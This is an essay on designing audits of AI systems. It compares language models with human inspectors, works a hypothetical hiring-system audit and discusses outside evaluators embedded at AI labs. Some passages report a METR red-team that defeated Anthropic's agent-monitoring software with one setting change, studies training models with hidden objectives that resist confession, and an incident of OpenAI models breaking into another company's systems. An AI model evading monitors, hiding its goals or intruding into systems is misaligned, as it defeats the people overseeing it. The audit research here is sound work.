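In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (Campos, Marques and Nakamura, 2025), four experienced inspectors and two models examined 16 screenshots of a prototype for children's intensive care. Together, the inspectors found 72 distinct problems, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash found 55 and GPT-4o found 52. Each model found more than any one inspector. The combined list had 127 problems, so thoroughness (the paper's "recall") was 57% for the four inspectors together, 43% for Gemini and 41% for GPT-4o. Validity (the paper's "precision") was 92% for the inspectors, 83% for Gemini and 82% for GPT-4o. The validity figures count duplicates as successes, and counting each problem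 once lowers GPT-4o's to 74%.

The three studies look less contradictory when the results are set against the same kind of list.

| Model | Share of the people's problems it found | Share of everyone's problems it found | Validity, without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Zhong and colleagues) | not reported | 75% | 66% |
| GPT-4o (Guerino and colleagues) | 21% | 44% | 60% |
| GPT-4o (Campos and colleagues) | 33% | 41% | 74% |
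| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Campos and colleagues) | 28% | 43% | 81% |

For the third column, the list of known problems includes the model's own discoveries, so a model that reports many problems will score well. The second column is a harder test, on which the models found between a fifth and a third of the problems people had found. None of the studies checked the problems by watching users.

### What the models missed

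GPT-4 often missed problems that spanned several screens. It found 6 of the 13 in Zhong's two apps, while the freelancers found 11. One freelancer noticed that the language app used "courses", "collections", "lessons" and "sessions" inconsistently, which nobody could see from a single screen.

Models also missed problems that appear only when someone uses the product. In Guerino's study, the experts linked 14 problems to flexibility and efficiency of use, and GPT-4o linked two. Lubos and colleagues likewise found that models often missed problems involving interaction or timing. In their study, six models predicted whether two experts would pass or fail each of 15 tasks. The best model agreed with the expert on 12 tasks and the worst two on 4, so the choice of model mattered a great deal.

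Screenshots also caused false alarms. In Guerino's study, nine of GPT-4o's 27 false alarms were guesses about behaviour that a screenshot can't show, such as a claim that the site did not respond to a click. The benefits agency's policy doesn't mention records, so a model that reads only the policy could make the same mistake and report that nobody records appeal decisions.

### What has changed with newer models

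Companies have since replaced all the models in these studies. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on work closer to a document audit in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* The models inspected benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks for measuring AI systems. Each task has instructions, a reference solution, a scoring script and a software environment, and the models had to find where these contradicted one another.

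Human experts had already corrected 17 of 50 biology tasks, and the researchers divided those corrections into 24 separate faults. Claude Opus 4.6 found the most of any model, 13 of the 24 (54%). The five models together found 20 (83%), and the audit cost less than $15. It also produced 272 findings that matched none of the 24 faults. The researchers narrowed these to five likely faults in under an hour. In one task, the reference solution silently dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models caught this, which the experts had missed.

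Measurement has improved too. *UXBench* (2026) scores a model's critique by whether a web page improves when someone repairs it as the critique suggests. GPT-5.4 ranked first of eight models in both automated scoring and human review, although the two rankings differed in the middle (rank correlation 0.64). The score reflects whether the advice is useful, but it does not account for problems the critique misses. Other researchers are working on the weakness of judging from still images, for example in *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026).

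These studies don't repeat the 2025 comparisons, so we can't tell how many problems a newer model would find that GPT-4o missed. They do suggest that current models are useful for comparing documents, which is a large part of many governance audits.

### Judging compliance with the AI Act

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models judge whether technical documentation complies with the EU AI Act, a task that providers of high-risk AI systems will soon face. Companies rarely publish such documents, so the researchers had a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, write them. It invented AI systems for eight uses, such as credit scoring and exam proctoring. For each system and each of five articles of the Act, it planned ways of complying with or breaking the article, then wrote an excerpt of documentation to fit the plan. A third of the 120 excerpts were meant to comply.

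Six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, rated each excerpt's probability of compliance from 1 to 5, with three raters per excerpt. Their agreement was 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two raters. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from one unusually strict rater and one unusually lenient one, and without them alpha would have been 0.79. For one excerpt about managing the risks of credit scoring, the three ratings were 1, 5 and 5.

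Ten models then rated the same excerpts. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts' median rating, with a weighted kappa of 0.86, and was within one point of it on all but 7 excerpts. The weakest, o3 mini, had a kappa of 0.62. It was also too lenient, rating 54% of the excerpts above the experts' median and only 2% below it. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its leniency but made it less accurate in other ways.

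Gemini's higher score, 0.86 compared with 0.65 for the lawyers, does not show that it was more reliable. The median of three ratings is easier to agree with than a single colleague's rating because it removes much of each person's strictness or leniency. The kappa also uses quadratic weights, which give substantial credit for near misses.

The greater limitation for auditors is that the test included only faults that GPT-4.1 mini had written into the text. A model with a perfect score on this test could still approve the benefits agency, because the agency's documents give no sign that the review unit is empty.

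In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) put 110 questions about the Act to three general-purpose models and five purpose-built assistants. They concluded that specialist development alone does not guarantee better performance.

### Ten runs of one model are not ten evaluators

A model's output varies from run to run, so an audit team might run it ten times and combine the results. Platt and colleagues measured this variation by having GPT-4o evaluate 30 websites in three fresh sessions each and comparing its judgments of whether a site violated each of the ten heuristics. Any two sessions agreed 82% to 85% of the time. But GPT-4o reported a violation in roughly four out of five judgments, so two sessions would have agreed about 70% of the time by chance, and kappa was only about 0.5. The sessions gave the same severity rating in only about 56% of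 cases.

Zhong and colleagues repeated their evaluation over three months and from two accounts, and found that later runs reproduced about 94% of the first run's reports. They consider this stability a strength, and it does help anyone comparing two versions of an app. But it makes repeated runs less useful for finding new problems, because they miss the same ones.

Suppose an AI system has 100 problems. The model can detect 64 of them, each with a 94% probability in any run, and never detects the other 36. One run finds about 60 problems, so the detection rate appears to be 0.6. At that rate, the discovery formula predicts that ten runs will find more than 99 problems, but they will find only 64.

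Capture-recapture wouldn't reveal the error, because two runs with the same blind spots would give an estimated total of 64.

In this example, the nine extra runs add about 4 problems. A person who finds 18% of the problems, as the average freelancer did with Zhong's rental app, would add 6 or 7 of the 36 that the model can't find, provided that person's findings are unrelated to the model's.

### How much do different models help?

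Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked how many independent judges a panel of models is worth. If k judges have an average correlation of φ (phi) between their errors, the answer is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges are worth nine votes if their average correlation, φ, is 0, and one vote if it is 1. Kohli had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more such models could not raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Simulated panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same kinds of task.

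When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Choosing models from different companies helped little, and the most closely correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), retraining a model from a different random starting point also helped little, with the second copy adding the equivalent of only 0.11 independent judges.

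Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them.

A checklist's wording could be one cause of shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that a specialised decision model had made with high confidence when applying written criteria. Three language models judged the same items and repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. One possible explanation in the paper is that the criterion's text clearly pointed to one answer but the human raters had chosen another. If so, a badly worded audit item would mislead every model in the same way.

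Most of this evidence comes from voting on fixed answers. Different models seem to help more when they search for problems, because a pooled list keeps correct findings that a vote would discard. Tu's five models together found 83% of the 24 faults, while the best single model found 54%. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 95%, missing one fault instead of four. Campos's figures show a similar pattern. Of the inspectors' 72 problems, Gemini found 20 and GPT-4o added another 13, but an independent evaluator with GPT-4o's detection rate would have added about 17.

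Combining models with people worked better still. In Campos's study, the two models together found 70% of the 127 problems, and the four inspectors plus Gemini found 84%. Precision fell from 92% for the inspectors alone to 88% with Gemini added. The 127 problems exclude any that all the inspectors and models missed, and everyone worked from the same 16 screenshots.

That last condition matters for an audit because if a person and a model both read the benefits agency's policy and look at its web form, both may record a working route of appeal, whether or not it works. The person adds most by doing something the model has not done, such as phoning the review unit to ask about a claim.

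## How should an AI audit be designed in the light of this evidence?

Researchers have tested most of the measures below on websites, software or restaurants rather than on the governance of AI, so the case for them rests partly on analogy. Their costs also vary widely. Better criteria take some drafting time, while auditors who work inside a company for months cost more than most organisations can afford.

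### Criteria that name their evidence

The two auditors of the benefits agency disagreed because their checklist required an "implemented" mechanism for human intervention without specifying what would count as proof. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes a remedy, the criterion audit, modelled on financial auditing. An independent auditor judges the system against public criteria. Each criterion must let the auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence they can obtain during the audit. The organisation first submits documents, and a criterion counts as only provisionally met until the auditor has verified the evidence.

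For the agency, such a criterion might read: "Staff decided at least 95% of last year's review requests within 30 days. The evidence is the request log, the staff rota, and 50 decisions that the auditor picks from the log." Having a web form would not be enough for the agency to pass.

Support for this measure is indirect. The two assessors of open-source AI projects disagreed mostly where a project described a control but the files contained no separate evidence of it. Students who had to justify each predicted usability problem were right more often, though they were inspecting a different product. Most of the extra work falls to whoever writes the criteria, who must decide in advance what counts as proof, and to organisations that have not been keeping records.

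Auditors who are given precise criteria may look for nothing else. If a criterion covers only whether appeals are decided on time, for example, an agency can meet it by rejecting every appeal unread. The checklist should therefore end with an open item where the auditor reports any harm the criteria don't cover.

### Who should inspect

The best single auditor knows both how to audit and how the field works, as Nielsen's telephone specialists did. Such people are scarce. An organisation that can't find one can pair an experienced AI auditor with someone who knows the field, such as a welfare adviser, but Nielsen's experiment doesn't show whether such a pair does as well as one person with both skills.

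People affected by the system can report failures that no document records, such as a review that never arrives. The evidence for including them in the audit team is weaker. The accessibility experiment showed that blind users run into problems that official criteria leave out, but it did not test whether audit teams find more problems when they include such users. One claimant can't speak for all the others, so the team needs to recruit from several groups. It also needs to pay these people for their time and explain the system to them in plain language.

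The strongest evidence supports having several auditors work separately, each writing a full list of problems before seeing anyone else's. In study after study, a second evaluator found problems the first had missed. This need not cost more, since an agency that can afford six weeks of work can hire three people for two weeks each. A single auditor's later weeks may add little, because teams that spent more hours in the STRIDE security study did not measurably find more threats. The drawbacks are that there will be more false alarms to check and agency staff will have to answer some questions three times.

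The three auditors should all cover the whole checklist, so that their agreement can be measured. But each can start somewhere different, one with a refused claim, another with a caseworker's screen and the third with the data. Each should also request documents separately, so that they don't all depend on one compliance officer.

Auditors should also change from time to time. Florida's restaurant inspectors reported more violations in places that were new to them, though some of the extra reports may have been false alarms. Because a newcomer needs time to learn the system, a team of three could replace one member each year. Every audit would then have one new auditor and two who remember what was promised the year before.

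### Merging the lists

The auditors should agree how to merge their lists before anyone has findings to defend. One workable rule is to count two findings as the same if a single repair would remove both. Under this rule, the benefits agency's empty review unit and its single-language request form are separate findings. Using the same rule each year makes the counts comparable and takes perhaps a day's work. It can't make them correct, because Hornbæk and Frøkjær's experiments suggest that there is no single correct way to match findings.

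The rule also has to cover findings that only one auditor reported. Dropping them would discard real problems, as the hotel website study showed. A better rule is to keep each finding until someone produces evidence against it. The auditors can then meet to correct errors and think of new problems without a confident colleague talking anyone out of a correct finding.

### Trying the system as well as reading about it

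Someone on the audit team should send in a test case and follow it to the end. Nielsen found that missing elements were especially hard to notice on paper, and a recent trial at Anthropic also supports testing the system directly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, held in March 2026, in which one person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's own AI agents. Changing a single setting caused the software to misclassify the agents' activity, which made it much less likely that anyone would monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

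A reviewer with only the policy documents would have had little chance of finding it. This is one case without a comparison group, so it can't show how much testing adds on average. Testing also requires access, a safe place to run the tests, and time. If the agency promises a decision in 30 days, the auditor may have to wait the full 30 days to check whether it keeps that promise.

### Three auditors and a hiring system

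For example, suppose a supermarket chain uses an AI system to score applicants for shop jobs. To audit the system, the chain hires a statistician who has audited similar tools, an employment lawyer, and a disability adviser who has helped people apply through the system. Each works alone for two weeks.

The three auditors report 15, 12 and 10 problems, which merge into 25 distinct ones. The statistician and the lawyer share 6, the statistician and the adviser 5, and the lawyer and the adviser 4, so their average any-two agreement is 25%. They then check every finding and drop three, each reported by only one person, which leaves 22. For example, the lawyer had reported that the chain had no policy on how long it keeps applicants' data, but the chain produced one.

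| Who reported the problem | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All three auditors | 3 | Nobody has compared scores by age |
| Exactly two | 6 | Rejected applicants receive no reason |
| Only one | 13 | Requests for extra time on the test go to an unread mailbox |

How many problems did all three miss? The capture-recapture formula for two lists puts the total at 25 or 26, whichever pair of auditors we use, so only three or four would remain. But the formula assumes that all problems are equally easy to find, and the 13 that only one person noticed suggest otherwise. The statistician Anne Chao devised a version that allows for differences. For three auditors who work independently, it becomes:

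estimated minimum unfound = (found by exactly one)² / (3 × found by exactly two)

Here that is 13² / (3 × 6), or about 9. This would estimate the number of problems not yet found if every problem were equally visible, but the true number will tend to be higher if some are harder to see than others.

Small changes to the list of findings can change the figure of 9 considerably. It would have been 14 if the auditors had left the three false alarms on the list. A stricter reader who split two of the shared findings into four separate ones would get 24, and a more lenient reader who joined four of the single findings into two pairs would get 3. With only three auditors, the chain should treat the 9 as a warning that the list is incomplete, not as a measurement.

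A simpler calculation helps the chain decide whether to hire a fourth auditor. The 13 problems that only one person found average about four per auditor. If the auditors are about equally good, a fourth would on average add slightly fewer than four confirmed problems, because the others have already found some of the easy ones. The chain can compare that with two weeks' fees without knowing how many problems exist.

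### Wording the report

The report should also state how the auditors worked. When Staufer and colleagues scored reports on AI models from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 2 (fully disclosed), the average was 1.25 for describing what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The supermarket's auditors could cover all of this in a paragraph:

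> The company chose and paid us. Three of us worked alone for two weeks each, and we confirmed 22 problems, 13 of which only one of us noticed. Any two of us agreed on about a quarter of what we reported. We probably missed between 3 and 24 others, by our rough estimates, plus any that none of us knew how to look for. The vendor did not let us see its training data. If the vendor changes the scoring model, these findings may no longer apply.

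The paragraph on how many problems the audit may have missed takes almost no effort to write, but clients may dislike it. A chain that wants reassurance could hire a firm that reports fewer problems and leaves the paragraph out. Whoever requires the audit may therefore have to require the paragraph too.

No experiment shows that readers of such a report make better decisions. The argument for including these facts is that a certificate without them looks the same whether one person spent an afternoon on the audit or three people spent six weeks.

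### Testing the auditors with planted faults

Planting faults is the most direct way to test an audit, because the person who planted them knows what the auditors should find. An audit firm could copy the benefits agency's records, add ten faults to the copy and give it to a team that doesn't know what the faults are. The firm should use a copy because disabling a real appeal route to test an auditor would harm claimants.

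A test with ten faults gives only a rough estimate of a team's detection rate. If the team finds six, the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 88%. If it finds 24 out of 40, the interval narrows to about 43% to 75%. A single client will seldom pay for a test with 40 faults, but a regulator or professional body could build one set of records and use it to test many firms. Whoever builds it should also prepare some faultless sets to count false alarms.

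In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams that didn't know the objective to investigate the model. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. This fits the view that auditors need deep access, but only one team lacked it, so the difference could also come from skill or luck.

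Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, using four methods to plant each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a secret political loyalty and opposition to AI regulation. The auditor, an AI agent run by Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

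The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. Success rose to 58.0% with the most useful additional tool, which had another AI write many varied fragments of text for the model to continue. Some tools that revealed good evidence when the researchers tested them alone did not help the agent, because it hardly used them, couldn't tell the useful evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion. One tool, which altered the model's internal workings to make it more honest, reduced success to 22.3%. An auditor who gains access to more of a company's files could also overlook or misinterpret the useful evidence.

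Two ways of searching were also better at finding different faults. Using ordinary chat alone, the agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it could also read transcripts from an automated testing program, it found the animal-welfare behaviour less often (37 runs) and the deference more often (41). The overall success rate was 35.5% with chat alone and 30.9% with the transcripts, so someone who compared only those rates might have discarded the transcripts.

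How well these figures predict the results of real audits depends on how closely the planted faults resemble real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models often confessed when asked directly. They considered this unrealistic, so they trained the models not to confess. The results still depended heavily on how the behaviours were planted. With the best tool, the agent identified 83% to 87% of the behaviours in models that had learned them from written descriptions. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and its benefit largely disappeared when those models had also had the stronger training against confessing.

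The test was also easier than a real audit because the agent knew there was exactly one behaviour to find. A real auditor doesn't know whether anything is wrong, and so may be tempted to stop early. With ten guesses per run, some were usually wrong, and the success rate doesn't count those false alarms. Planted faults are therefore better for comparing two audit methods on the same task than for predicting what share of real faults either would find. In governance audits, they could at least show whether auditors miss obvious faults. If most audit firms overlooked a planted review unit with no staff, regulators would have good reason to doubt their certificates.

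### Assessors inside the company

Several AI companies have begun to let outsiders work alongside their staff. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Syzov (2026) reports in a Ukrainian article that the team has company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk staff. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

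Working inside an organisation helps assessors follow up on surprises and compare documents with practice, which the first auditor of the benefits agency failed to do. How much it helps depends on the terms of access. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into another company's systems. The investigators could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

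OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the company's new programme falls far short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the assessors credible and their investigations valuable, but agrees that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

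Some of these assessors don't work from a fixed list. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or refute the developer's own safety claims. A specific claim gives the assessor something definite to test, which is the main advantage of a criterion audit. But a company can avoid trouble by claiming little, so someone else should be able to add claims for the assessor to test.

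### Independence, redaction and cost

Assessors who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to criticise it. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, and METR took no payment for its latest assessment of Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that these safeguards aren't enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors. He adds that METR is too small and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at will.

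The last objection is the hardest to answer while the arrangement is voluntary. A law can fix the problem, and Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois now requires large developers of advanced AI to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules. To limit personal ties, they point to banking, where some senior US examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Rotating assessors would also help. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment because AI systems change so quickly, but an assessor who stays for years may become as used to the place as Florida's inspectors did.

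Redaction rights limit what people outside the audit can learn. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are fairly strict on the company, but they still let it keep important evidence from the public. In an assessment published in November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

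When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the missing material because it could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Outsiders have only METR's judgment to go on and can't measure how reliable it is. One solution would be to let a second assessor see the same evidence under the same confidentiality rules and reach a conclusion before reading METR's. The two assessors could then publish how far they agreed without revealing anything confidential.

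Companies may also want time to fix faults before an audit is published. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include such time. This is reasonable for a security hole that attackers could use. The report should still describe the fault as the assessor found it, or readers will see only a repaired system and underestimate how often things go wrong. METR (2026) set a useful precedent when it updated its review of an Anthropic risk report by publishing both versions, with an appendix on the differences.

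Access of this kind takes a lot of staff time. METR's November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, mainly to answer a single question. That is about 27 weeks of one person's work, compared with six for the supermarket's audit. Charnock and colleagues also warn that few organisations are qualified to do this work, so assessors working inside one company are unavailable to others.

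### When a simple checklist is enough

Financial auditors offer different levels of assurance. For "reasonable assurance", they gather enough evidence to state that the accounts are fairly presented. For "limited assurance", they do less work and report only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise. In 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a similar scale for advanced AI, ranging from time-limited audits to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

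A simpler scale could cover ordinary AI systems as well:

| What the auditor does | What a good result supports | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Checks documents and clear-cut items | The required notices and policies exist | Low stakes, or duties with a yes-or-no answer |
| Verifies records and follows test cases | The named controls worked in the cases examined | Decisions about jobs, benefits or credit |
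| Works inside the company and designs new tests | Specific safety claims survived attempts to refute them | Developers of the most capable models |

The rows correspond roughly to how much harm a missed problem could do. Companies with a top-row result could mislead people by advertising it as simply "audited", so the certificate should name the level.

For many organisations the top row is the right choice. A village library with a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours can't hire three auditors, and wouldn't gain much if it did. Some duties are also clear-cut for organisations of any size. For example, one competent person can check in minutes whether an employer has posted its bias audit. The catalogue from the NAO and its partners comes with a tool that lists the controls auditors will expect, so public bodies can prepare their evidence and fix any missing records before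 an audit.

A quick checklist can also be used often. If the benefits agency's own staff checked every month whether anyone had decided the latest appeals, they would discover the empty review unit within weeks, while a thorough audit every three years might come too late for hundreds of claimants. But the checklist has to include the right item. An organisation with only an afternoon available might do best to skip the checklist, submit a request for human review and see whether anyone answers.
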